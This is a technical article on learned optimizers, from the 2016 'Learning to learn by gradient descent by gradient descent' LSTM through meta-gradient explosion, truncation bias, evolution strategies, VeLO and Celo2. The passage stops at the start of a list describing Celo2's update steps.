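# "Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent" and Learned Optimizers

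## The 2016 method and what its experiments showed

A learned optimizer is a rule, produced by training, for adjusting the weights of a neural network. People wrote nearly all the rules in common use by hand. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the handwritten rule with a small neural network, and trained that network according to how well it trained others. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two were also at Oxford. The title is literal because one round of gradient descent produces the rule that carries out another. Writers on AI safety later cited the paper as evidence that a neural network can learn an optimization algorithm.

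### Loss, gradients and hand-designed optimizers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its entry:

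θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇f(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and α for the learning rate, which scales the step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient by working backwards from the loss through the network, and takes roughly as much computation as the loss itself. That is still a lot of computation on a large dataset, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

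A single learning rate for all weights is crude, because gradients in different layers can differ by orders of magnitude. Two remedies were already common by 2014. Momentum averages recent gradients, so that a consistent direction builds up and noise cancels out. RMSprop divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its typical size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the two ideas. For each weight separately, and with their default settings, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient ∇(t) and one of its square:

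m(t) = 0.9 m(t−1) + 0.1 ∇(t)

v(t) = 0.999 v(t−1) + 0.001 ∇(t)²

The weight then moves by −α m(t)/√v(t), with α = 0.001. (Both averages start at zero, so Adam rescales them to correct for this early on, and it adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If a weight's gradient holds steady, whether at 0.01 or at 10, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by 0.001. When the gradient keeps flipping sign, m(t) stays near zero and the steps shrink.

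Adam and a close variant, AdamW, both designed by hand, became the standard optimizers for deep learning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) count more than a hundred optimizers in *OmniOpt* and find that none is best on every measure. The main recent alternative is Muon, also designed by hand, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas Adam treats them as separate numbers. In the benchmark *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), run on small models, Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison when both used the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on language models when the two were compared by training time.

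Andrychowicz and colleagues observed that machine learning had advanced by replacing hand-designed features, such as edge detectors for images, with features learned from data, while the learning algorithms themselves were still designed by hand. Research communities had each built optimizers for their own kinds of problem. The No Free Lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready (1997) gave a reason to specialize. In combinatorial optimization, no algorithm beats random search when averaged over all possible problems, so any gain has to come from exploiting the structure of a narrower class. A trained optimizer can learn to do this from example problems in the class, without a human designer having to analyse their structure.

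"Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent" uses a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as the trained optimizer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a state, a list of numbers, from each item to the next. Its state is held in memory cells with gates, small trained units that control how much new information enters a cell, how much old content remains and how much reaches the output. The gates let the LSTM retain information over many steps, so the optimizer can combine the current gradient with earlier ones, as momentum does.

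The idea of training a learning rule was about 25 years old by 2016. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier, 1990) proposed writing the rule that changes a network's connections as a function with its own parameters, and fitting those parameters by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm. *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1995) studied how well a rule fitted on one set of tasks works on another. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) described a recurrent network that can read and rewrite any of its own weights, including those that control the rewriting. Schmidhuber derived a gradient-descent procedure for training it but ran no experiments, and expected the procedure to get stuck often in poor solutions. The closest forerunner was the work of Sepp Hochreiter, Steven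 Younger and Peter Conwell, who used gradient descent to train an LSTM on examples drawn from many different functions. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) reported that the trained LSTM could learn a new quadratic function of two variables from about 30 examples with its weights frozen, storing what it learned in its state. That LSTM was both the learner and the learning rule, and it took in examples and output predictions, whereas the 2016 LSTM takes in gradients and outputs changes to a second network. In NIPS's 2016 reviews of *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, one of the six referees thought this built-in bias toward gradient-based rules was the real novelty, and complained that the draft undersold the 2001 work.

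### The update rule and how it was trained

Call the network or function under training the optimizee, with parameters θ, and write φ for the LSTM's own weights and h(t) for its state. Each step has two parts. The LSTM takes the current gradient and its state, and returns an update g(t) and a new state:

[g(t), h(t+1)] = LSTM(∇(t), h(t); φ)

The update is then added to the optimizee's parameters:

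θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t)

The formula has no minus sign and no learning rate. An untrained LSTM outputs arbitrary changes, so it has to learn both the direction and the size of a useful step, in a process called meta-training.

Meta-training needs its own loss, the meta-objective. The natural choice would be the optimizee's loss at the end of a run. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a sum over the whole run instead:

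L(φ) = E[ w(1) f(θ(1)) + w(2) f(θ(2)) + … + w(T) f(θ(T)) ]

E is the average over optimizees f drawn from the chosen class, T is the number of steps, and w(t) is the weight given to step t. Setting w(T) to 1 and the other weights to 0 would give the natural choice, which counts only the loss at the final step. The LSTM then couldn't learn from any part of the run that leaves out that step. All the paper's experiments set every w(t) to 1, so each step provides a training signal and the LSTM can learn from partial runs.

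The change also alters what counts as a good optimizer. In a hypothetical 100-step run, one optimizer brings the loss from 2 down to 0.5 in ten steps and stays there, for a sum of about 57. Another takes 60 steps to go steadily from 2 to 0.1 and stays there, for a sum of about 67. The first has the lower meta-training loss, although its final loss is five times as high. A NIPS referee commented on the draft that equal weights reward fast convergence and might lead the LSTM to concentrate on the start of a run, where most of the improvement happens.

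Lowering L(φ) by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in φ would change the losses along the run. Unrolling makes this possible by treating successive update steps as one long computation, in which the LSTM's output at step 1 changes θ(2), which changes the loss at step 2, and so on. Backpropagation through the whole computation then gives a gradient for φ. Adam used this gradient to adjust φ, with a learning rate found by random search, so training the learned optimizer still relied on a hand-designed one.

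Unrolling uses a lot of memory because backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every step. One NIPS referee estimated that each step requires about 160 stored values per optimizee parameter. For an optimizee with 12,288 parameters, the size used in the image-styling experiment below, 32 steps would require about 63 million values. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore truncated backpropagation by dividing each run into segments, usually of 20 steps, and passing gradients back only within a segment. The optimizee continues from one segment to the next, but the training signal for an update omits the update's effect on the loss after its segment ends. This bias caused problems when researchers tried longer runs.

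As a second shortcut, Andrychowicz and colleagues treated each gradient fed to the LSTM as if it did not depend on φ. The gradient at step 5 does depend on φ, because it is computed at the optimizee's current parameters, which are the result of the LSTM's earlier updates. Including this dependence would require second derivatives of f, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters move and take a lot of computation. Meta-training still accounts for how an early update changes later losses by moving the parameters, but not for how it changes the gradients the LSTM receives later.

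### One small network, copied for every parameter

Andrychowicz and colleagues made the optimizer coordinatewise, applying a small LSTM with two layers of 20 units to each optimizee parameter separately. An LSTM that took in all of a network's gradients at once, tens of thousands of numbers, would need an enormous state and far more weights than the network it was training. The coordinatewise LSTM uses the same weights φ for every parameter but keeps a separate state for each, built up from that parameter's gradients, so parameters with different histories can receive different updates. A standard LSTM of this size has about 5,000 weights, however large the optimizee.

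Like Adam and RMSprop, the design is limited by working one coordinate at a time, so each copy of the LSTM has no information about the other parameters. In an appendix, Andrychowicz and colleagues described two extensions that let the copies share information. One averages some of the LSTM's cells across all parameters at every step. The other adds a shared memory, modelled on the classical method BFGS, which estimates the loss surface's curvature from past gradients. According to one referee, neither extension significantly improved on the basic version.

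The raw gradients needed treatment before they entered the LSTM. Their sizes vary widely between layers, and a neural network tends to respond to its larger inputs and neglect small variations. Taking logarithms compresses the range, but the logarithm of a number runs off to minus infinity as the number approaches zero. The solution was to turn each gradient ∇ into a pair of inputs, with a constant p set to 10:

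- if |∇| is at least e^(−p), the pair is (log|∇| / p, sign of ∇);
- if |∇| is smaller, the pair is (−1, e^p ∇).

The threshold e^(−10) is about 0.000045. A gradient of 0.01 is above it and has a natural logarithm of −4.6, which is divided by 10 to give the inputs (−0.46, 1). A gradient of −0.01 gives (−0.46, −1). A gradient of 0.000001 is below the threshold and becomes (−1, 0.022). Above the threshold, the first number represents the gradient's size and the second its direction. Below it, the second number shrinks smoothly to zero as the gradient does. Multiplying all the inputs by a suitable constant also worked, though less robustly. One referee objected that tuning this treatment by hand for each problem conflicted with the aim of removing hand design from optimizers.

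### Four experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the learned optimizer with four hand-designed ones: SGD, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a form of momentum. They tuned the learning rate of each hand-designed optimizer on each problem, keeping the rate that gave the best final error, and left other settings, such as Adam's decay rates, at the defaults of the Torch7 library. For the learned optimizer, they kept the version with the best validation loss and averaged its performance over freshly sampled test problems. They reported the results as curves of loss against steps, with no tables of final values, so readers have to estimate the size of each advantage from a plot. The curves also don't show how long each step takes or how much computation meta-training requires.

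The simplest optimizees were quadratic functions of ten variables, f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², where W was a 10-by-10 matrix and y a vector, both filled with random numbers. The LSTM was trained on functions from this family and then tested on new ones, for 100 steps each. It beat all four baselines by a wide margin.

The next optimizee was a small classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer of 20 units and about 16,000 weights. Runs again lasted 100 steps, each on a batch of 128 images, with 20-step unrolls. During meta-training, only the starting weights and the choice of images differed from run to run. The LSTM optimizer clearly outperformed Adam, RMSprop and Nesterov's method, which all did about equally well.

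This experiment also included the main tests of meta-generalization, which is how well the optimizer works outside the conditions it was trained under. The learned optimizer kept its lead when the run was extended to 200 steps, when the network had 40 hidden units, and when it had two hidden layers. It failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the network's activation function from the sigmoid to the ReLU, even though the digits and the number of units stayed the same. An activation function is the simple formula each unit applies to its summed input. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any input into the range from 0 to 1, while the ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

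They attributed the failure to the ReLU making the training dynamics too different, and did not investigate further. This is plausible because the LSTM receives only a stream of gradients for each weight, not the images or the architecture, so whatever it learned must be tuned to how those gradients behave. Doubling the width of a sigmoid network probably changes that behaviour little, whereas a new activation function changes how gradients pass through every unit. The ReLU itself was not the obstacle, since the next experiment used it in both meta-training and testing. The learned optimizer failed to transfer from one activation function to the other, and practitioners often make that kind of change without having to replace Adam.

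The third experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The optimizee had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer of 32 units. The two kinds of layer differ too much for one shared LSTM, so Andrychowicz and colleagues trained two, one for the convolutional weights and one for the fully connected weights. The pair reduced the loss much faster than the baselines, and the advantage was larger on subsets with only five or two of the categories. A version meta-trained only on the categories missing from those subsets did almost as well, so the optimizer had not simply adapted to particular categories of image. However, all of these tests used the same optimizee architecture.

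The last experiment tested the optimizer on style transfer, which produces an image with the content of a photograph and the style of a painting. The loss is the sum of terms for content, style and smoothness, and the parameters are the colour values of the pixels. Meta-training used 1,800 photographs but only one style, at 64 by 64 pixels, with 128-step runs and 32-step unrolls. On test photographs with the same style and resolution, the LSTM optimizer beat every baseline. Andrychowicz and colleagues then changed both the style and the resolution, which they doubled, raising the number of parameters from 12,288 to 49,152. The coordinatewise design allows this because a larger image only needs more copies of the same LSTM. The researchers reported that the optimizer still performed "very well", a slightly weaker claim than the one for the original conditions.

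The researchers also tracked single colour values through a run and compared the LSTM's updates with those SGD and Adam would have proposed at the same points. The LSTM's updates were larger than those of SGD or Adam, and they showed a kind of momentum that was noisier than Adam's and apparently had a shorter memory. When plotted against the current gradient, the LSTM's update often jumped from one level to another, as Adam's does, but sometimes in the opposite direction.

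The referees liked the idea better than the evidence for it. The draft they read lacked the CIFAR-10 experiment, so only the MNIST experiment trained a neural network, and one referee called it the least convincing of the set. That referee thought the method most promising where someone has to solve nearly the same problem thousands of times, which fits image styling well but training a new network rather poorly. Another referee still held, after reading the authors' reply, that they had not shown that training an optimizer takes less work than tuning an ordinary one. The published version doesn't address either objection by measuring how much work training the optimizer takes. A third referee wanted to see whether the optimizer kept working over longer runs, since 100 steps on MNIST cover only a fifth of a single pass through the data, but the published MNIST curves stop at step 200.

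## Why longer training runs broke the method, and what the trained networks had learned, 2017 to 2020

In *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), Lv, Jiang and Li ran the longer test that the NIPS referee had asked for. They rebuilt the 2016 optimizer, meta-trained it on 100-step runs of the same small MNIST network, and then let it run for 10,000 steps. The loss stopped falling after about 400 steps and then rose sharply.

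Lv and colleagues' own design, RNNprop, did better. It kept the coordinatewise LSTM but fed it gradients rescaled as in Adam, and it capped the size of each update. During meta-training, they also rescaled the optimizee's parameters at random so that the LSTM could not memorize one good step size. RNNprop was also trained only on 100-step runs, yet it kept lowering the loss for all 10,000 steps. Well-tuned hand-designed optimizers still overtook it, but Adam did so only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01.

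The obvious next step was to meta-train on longer runs. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues explained why this was hard in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2019). Meta-training depends on the meta-gradient, the gradient of the meta-objective with respect to the optimizer's parameters. Backpropagation through a long run can make the meta-gradient explode, while cutting the run into short segments biases the meta-gradient.

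### Long unrolls and exploding meta-gradients

The explosion already appears in the simplest possible case. Let the optimizer be plain gradient descent, with the learning rate α as its only trainable parameter. Let the optimizee have a single weight w and the loss h·w²/2, where the constant h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is h·w, so every step multiplies the weight by the same factor:

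w(t+1) = w(t) − α h w(t) = (1 − αh) w(t)

After T steps the weight is (1 − αh)^T w(0), and the final loss is

f = (h/2) (1 − αh)^(2T) w(0)²

Differentiating with respect to α gives the meta-gradient:

df/dα = −T h² (1 − αh)^(2T−1) w(0)²

The number of steps appears in the exponent. With h and w(0) both equal to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Learning rate α | Factor per step | Meta-gradient, T = 20 | Meta-gradient, T = 100 |
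|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.00000008 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.33 | 0.00000008 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 823 | about 17 billion |

Over 100 training steps, a learning rate of 1.9 gives a meta-training gradient close to zero, while a slightly higher learning rate gives a gradient of 17 billion. No single step size for meta-training works for both.

In this example the meta-gradient explodes only when the run itself diverges, but in larger networks it can explode while the loss is still falling. With many weights, the factor 1 − αh becomes a matrix, I − αH(t), where I is the identity matrix and H(t), the Hessian, holds the curvatures at step t. The meta-gradient contains products of these matrices over the whole run, and such a product can grow exponentially if the matrices keep stretching some direction. They stretch directions where the curvature is above 2/α or negative, and negative curvature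 is common in neural networks.

Metz and colleagues illustrated a related problem with the function (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has one valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near w = 3.5. Starting from w = −1.2, they ran gradient descent with different momentum settings. With low momentum, the weight settled in the first valley, and with more, it rolled through to the second. With still more, it swung between the two before settling in one. After a few steps, the loss was a smooth function of the momentum setting. After many steps, it had nearly vertical jumps, because a tiny change in the setting could decide which valley the run ended in.

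Real networks behaved much the same way. The researchers trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1 percent, and kept every source of randomness fixed. The runs began almost identically but finished with drastically different weights.

### Short segments and biased meta-gradients

Andrychowicz and colleagues had mostly avoided the explosion by passing gradients back through segments of only 20 steps. To measure how much this harms training, Metz and colleagues again reduced the learned optimizer to one number, the learning rate of Adam, on a small MNIST network. They started it at 0.001, close to the best value, and trained it by gradient descent on runs of 10,000 steps, varying only the segment length. Short segments pushed the learning rate down, away from the best value, and the loss rose, while segments of 1,000 or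 10,000 steps pushed the rate up and the loss fell.

Summed over a run, the gradients from the short segments tended to point in the opposite direction to the true meta-gradient. This bias persisted when the researchers used other settings of Adam, or plain SGD, to adjust the learning rate.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, had already explained how such a bias can arise. They studied meta-objectives that score only a short run, which leave out late consequences much as short segments do. The loss surface of a neural network often resembles a long, narrow valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Noise from small batches repeatedly pushes the weights up the walls. Cutting the learning rate reduces this bouncing and immediately lowers the loss, but it also slows progress along the floor, where most of the eventual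 improvement occurs. A meta-objective that covers only a few steps includes the immediate drop in loss but leaves out most of the effect of slower progress later.

Wu and colleagues measured this bias on a noisy quadratic function of 1,000 variables. A short-sighted schedule, which chose the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimize the expected loss one step later, finished with a loss of 63.86. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. The bias occurs only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. When the researchers removed the noise, the short-sighted schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that, for SGD without momentum, the short-sighted schedule is optimal when all directions have the same curvature and noise. Training a neural network usually involves both noise and very unequal curvatures.

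They found the same pattern on MNIST, where they fitted a starting learning rate and a rate of decay to runs of different lengths. The schedule fitted to 100 steps did better at first, but by step 20,000 its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000 steps. In another experiment, they adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and it soon fell so low that training became very slow. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from the lookahead, but the learning rate then rose too high and training became unstable.

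These experiments tuned only learning rates and momentum. Wu and colleagues argued that the result should extend to full learned optimizers, since an update rule can implicitly contain a learning-rate schedule. This seems right for the 2016 LSTM, whose state could encode such a schedule. But short-horizon bias may not have been the only cause of the collapse after 400 steps, because the LSTM was also receiving gradients unlike any in its meta-training.

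### Smoothing the meta-objective

The remedy of Metz and colleagues was to blur the cliffs. Instead of minimizing the meta-objective L(φ) at one exact setting of the optimizer's parameters φ, they minimized its average over nearby settings:

L_smooth(φ) = E[ L(φ + σn) ]

Here n is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the width of the blur. They used σ² = 0.01 throughout. A cliff in L becomes a slope in L_smooth, because the average near the edge includes settings on both sides.

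There are two ways to estimate the gradient of this average. The first draws several noisy copies of φ, backpropagates through a run with each and averages the results. It is precise when the surface is gentle, but a single copy near a cliff can ruin the average. The second, evolution strategies (ES), doesn't backpropagate at all. It runs the optimizer with φ + σn and with φ − σn, compares the two losses and contributes

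[L(φ + σn) − L(φ − σn)] · n / (2σ)

to the estimate. With σ = 0.1 and losses of 2.0 and 1.5, the pair contributes 2.5n, and meta-training then moves φ a little way against n. A cliff between the two points does no special harm, because only the difference in height enters the formula. The drawback is that each pair tests just one random direction, so on a gentle surface ES is much noisier than backpropagation.

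Metz and colleagues computed both estimates and weighted each by the inverse of its measured variance. If the variances are 1 and 100, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01. The variance of the backpropagated estimate began about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES and ended about twenty orders of magnitude higher, so the weighting switched from backpropagation to ES as meta-training went on.

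This dealt with the explosion, which made longer segments possible and so reduced the bias. The researchers gradually lengthened the segments from 50 steps to 10,000 during meta-training. The learned optimizer was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and no recurrent state, applied to each parameter separately. Its inputs included the gradient, the parameter's value, the step number and running averages of past gradients. It trained small convolutional networks with about 20,000 parameters, each learning to sort images into ten categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The test tasks used categories that had not appeared in meta-training.

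Over 10,000 steps, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss on most of 100 test tasks than a version of Adam with eight tuned settings. The researchers tried more than 2,000 combinations of these settings in about 100,000 training runs, then chose one for the whole family of tasks rather than tuning Adam for each one. The learned optimizer processed 177 batches a second on a GPU, against 278 for Adam, but it still did better when the two were compared by estimated running time. A version meta-trained on training loss overfitted and did poorly on test images, but one meta-trained on validation loss, measured on held-out images, reached a lower test loss than the baselines.

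The optimizer did worse when Metz and colleagues trained it with either gradient estimate alone instead of combining the two. Fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps gave poor results, and those of 1,000 steps gave erratic ones. The advantage over Adam was narrower than the main result suggests. When they added batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, their optimizer beat Adam with a tuned learning rate in four of five attempts but lost to the eight-setting version of Adam.

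### Persistent evolution strategies

Researchers soon dropped the backpropagated half of this remedy. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) began meta-training with ES alone on segments of 240 to 360 steps. When progress stalled, they switched to a new method, persistent evolution strategies (PES), which removes the bias even when segments are short. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) describes PES in full.

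Ordinary ES on segments draws new noise for each segment and multiplies it by that segment's loss alone. If the noise in segment 1 leads to a better result in segment 3, the estimate misses the connection. PES keeps several copies of the optimizee running, each with its own noisy optimizer, and lets each copy continue from wherever its earlier noise has taken it. It also keeps a running total of the noise that each copy has received:

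ξ(k) = ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(k)

Here ε(k) is the noise added to φ in segment k, and ξ(k) is the total noise from segments 1 through k. PES multiplies the loss in segment k by ξ(k) and divides by σ². The loss in segment 3 is therefore multiplied by the summed noise from segments 1, 2 and 3, so the gradient estimate includes the effect of early changes to φ on later losses.

Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed meta-objective if φ stays fixed during a run. In practice φ changes after every segment, which reintroduces a small bias that low learning rates limit. The estimate can also be noisy. In a test on a learned optimizer, with 1,000-step runs cut into four-step segments, PES reached lower losses than ordinary ES and varied less between attempts. The test did not include the weighted estimator from 2019.

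PES then became a standard tool. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) used it for every learned optimizer they trained in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, and scored each one by its average loss over 2,000 steps. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) instead used ordinary ES for the large-scale optimizer in *VeLO*, because they had enough compute to apply it to complete runs. Unbiased estimates did not fully solve the problem of long runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) still use PES in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, and they find that meta-training focuses too much on early steps because each run usually starts again from random weights.

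### What the networks had learned

The 2019 optimizer received running averages of past gradients as inputs, which in effect gave it momentum, and it failed to converge without them. The 2016 LSTM received only gradients, and plots of its updates gave only hints of how it used them. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) examined the inner workings of networks that, like the LSTM, received only gradients. Its findings also bear on whether such a network counts as a mesa-optimizer, the AI safety term for a learned algorithm that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective.

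They trained optimizers on four tasks:

- linear regression on random data;
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two variables and a curved valley;
- a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interlocking crescents of points;
- a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits.

Each optimizer was a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with the gradient as its only input. To avoid truncation bias, the researchers backpropagated through complete runs, which limited the runs to 200 steps. For comparison, they tuned momentum, RMSprop and Adam separately on each task, trying 2,500 combinations of settings for each. The learned optimizer had the lowest average loss on all four tasks. As in 2016, this measure heavily weights the start of a run, and momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run on linear regression.

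Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for momentum inside the network by studying its fixed points. The optimizer's state s is a list of numbers, and at every step the network computes a new state F(s, ∇) from the old state and the gradient. A fixed point is a state that the network leaves unchanged when the gradient is zero, so F(s, 0) = s. The researchers searched for these states numerically and found that the optimizers settled at or near them as training converged.

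Close to a fixed point, even a complicated F is nearly linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes how a small displacement of the state changes in one step. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in which a displacement only shrinks or grows, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. Along one such direction, the state v follows the rule

v(t+1) = β v(t) + a ∇(t) + constant

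where β is the eigenvalue and a measures how strongly the gradient pushes in that direction. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that 35 percent of a gradient's effect on the state remains after ten steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, only 0.1 percent remains.

On the Rosenbrock function, one eigenvalue stood out, and moving the state along its direction shifted every update up or down, as accumulated momentum does. The most convincing case was an optimizer for linear regression that performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. Its dominant eigenvalue and the corresponding learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, which the researchers could also derive mathematically. Keeping only that direction of the network's dynamics hardly changed its behaviour. With further meta-training, the optimizer began to beat momentum. The MNIST optimizer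 had several such directions, each acting like momentum over a different timescale.

The researchers found the other mechanisms by holding the state fixed and plotting the update against the gradient. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. The curves flattened out for large gradients, which is a soft form of gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits step size. This effect was strong in the Rosenbrock optimizer and barely present in the one for linear regression. On MNIST, very large gradients produced smaller steps than moderate ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

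The optimizers for linear regression and MNIST had also learned a learning-rate schedule. When the researchers fed them only zeros, their states still drifted along a set path, and the effective learning rate rose and then fell. Practitioners often program a similar warm-up and decay by hand. The other two optimizers showed no clear schedule.

All four learned optimizers adapted their learning rates to the size of the gradients, as RMSprop does, but by a different mechanism. In three of them, a run of large gradients pulled the state toward a different set of fixed points, where the curve was shallower and the optimizer therefore took smaller steps for a given gradient. The MNIST optimizer had a line of fixed points with different learning rates. It also gave biases, the constants added to each unit's input, much lower learning rates than the other weights, and gave later layers higher rates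 than earlier ones. It received no direct information about which parameter was which. The researchers suspected that it distinguished parameters by the size of their gradients, but they had established only a correlation.

Most of what these networks learned was familiar techniques, with settings tuned to one task and some new mechanisms for carrying them out. The larger optimizer from 2020 learned a different kind of behavior, perhaps because its meta-objective was validation loss. Metz and colleagues (2020) tested it on the function (x − y)²/2, which is zero everywhere on the line x = y. Adam went to the nearest point on the line and stopped. The learned optimizer also moved toward the line but drifted toward the origin, as if the loss included a penalty for large weights.

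## From small tasks to billion-parameter models, 2017 to 2026

Meta-training takes far more computation than training one small network, so it is worthwhile only if people can reuse the resulting optimizer on many different networks. The 2016 LSTM failed when the network's activation function changed. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, tried to build an optimizer for general use. They arranged small recurrent networks in three levels: one with 10 units for each parameter, one with 20 units for each tensor (a block of weights, such as a layer's weight matrix), and one with 20 units for the whole optimizee. Averages passed up the levels and signals passed back down, so the optimizer could coordinate updates to different parameters.

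The meta-training problems were small mathematical tasks such as quadratic functions, curved valleys and logistic regression, and included no neural networks. Some had added noise or had most of the gradients set to zero. The meta-objective averaged the logarithm of the loss, so cutting the loss from 0.01 to 0.001 counted as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1, and progress late in a run still mattered. The optimizer trained four small neural networks about as well as Adam, RMSprop and momentum with tuned learning rates. On two large ImageNet classifiers it kept pace with tuned optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, then stopped making progress.

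In 2020, Metz and colleagues meta-trained a learned optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, language models and other neural networks. Adding more meta-training tasks improved its performance on unseen tasks. Without tuning, it did slightly better on average than Adam with a tuned learning rate, although results varied widely from task to task. It was slightly worse than tuned baselines on a 35-layer ImageNet classifier and needed more than five times as much memory per parameter as Adam.

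The researchers also used this optimizer to meta-train new copies of itself from random weights. This was a demanding test of meta-generalization, because none of the optimizer's own meta-training tasks involved training an optimizer. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 updates, the length of its own meta-training runs, but the results got worse after that.

### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

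VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", was an attempt at Google to solve the problem by scaling up. Metz and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tasks and a hundred times as much computation as in their 2020 work.

VeLO's design also reduces the computation needed at each step. A network that computes updates for individual parameters has to be tiny, because it must run a million times per step for a single 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix. VeLO therefore does most of its computation in an LSTM with 512 units, which runs only once per tensor. The LSTM's inputs include summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss and the fraction of the run already completed. Its outputs set the weights of a very small network, with two hidden layers of four units, which then computes the update for each parameter in the tensor. VeLO can thus apply a different rule to each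 tensor, and change that rule during the run, with little extra computation per parameter.

The researchers generated VeLO's meta-training tasks by randomly choosing an architecture, a dataset, a loss function and other settings. They varied the tasks further by, for example, delaying gradients or changing the numerical precision. The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run, the natural choice that Andrychowicz and colleagues had passed over in 2016. Evolution strategies on complete runs made this practical, but meta-training still took about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. Because only the final loss counted, the loss under VeLO sometimes levels off or even rises in the middle of a run, then falls sharply just before the planned end.

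The main test ran VeLO once on each of 83 fairly small tasks. The tasks resembled those in meta-training, and each took under an hour on one chip. VeLO beat 15 hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates on every task, and on about half the tasks Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on more than 85 percent of tasks, even after the researchers had tried 1,000 combinations of NAdamW settings for each task. On five of six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs. All these results are for training loss and compare optimizers by number of steps.

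Metz and colleagues also reported that VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on networks with more than about 500 million parameters, such as an image classifier with 650 million. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse at each step than Adafactor, an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. A language model with 100 million parameters often diverged until the researchers added weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights toward zero with a strength the user has to set. Few of the meta-training tasks had used networks with even 25 million parameters.

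VeLO also performed worse on runs of 200,000 steps or more, and it could not match Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Switching to VeLO after partly training a network with another optimizer made the loss jump immediately. This is a serious limitation because adapting an already trained network is one of the most common tasks in machine learning.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads. VeLO reached the training-loss targets more slowly than Adam, but scored better on the validation targets when compared by running time. Adam and the other baselines ran with default settings, so tuning them could have extended Adam's lead on training loss and reduced VeLO's advantage on validation. The paper also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. Users have to fix the total number of steps in advance, and VeLO's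 developers found that it performed poorly when a finished run was extended.

The two studies agree that VeLO can save people the work of tuning, at least on small and medium-sized networks, but differ on whether it trains faster than Adam on larger workloads. Neither gives a reason to use it on the largest models, where faster training would save the most money.

### Celo2: learning less of the optimizer

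Later researchers tried to get similar results with far less computation. *Celo* (2025) introduced an optimizer that took only 24 GPU-hours to meta-train. It did somewhat worse than VeLO, and it failed on large networks. In *Celo2* (2026), Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky attributed that failure to learning a step-size schedule along with the update rule. Their new optimizer learned only the rule, and the user set the step size.

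Each Celo2 update has five steps:

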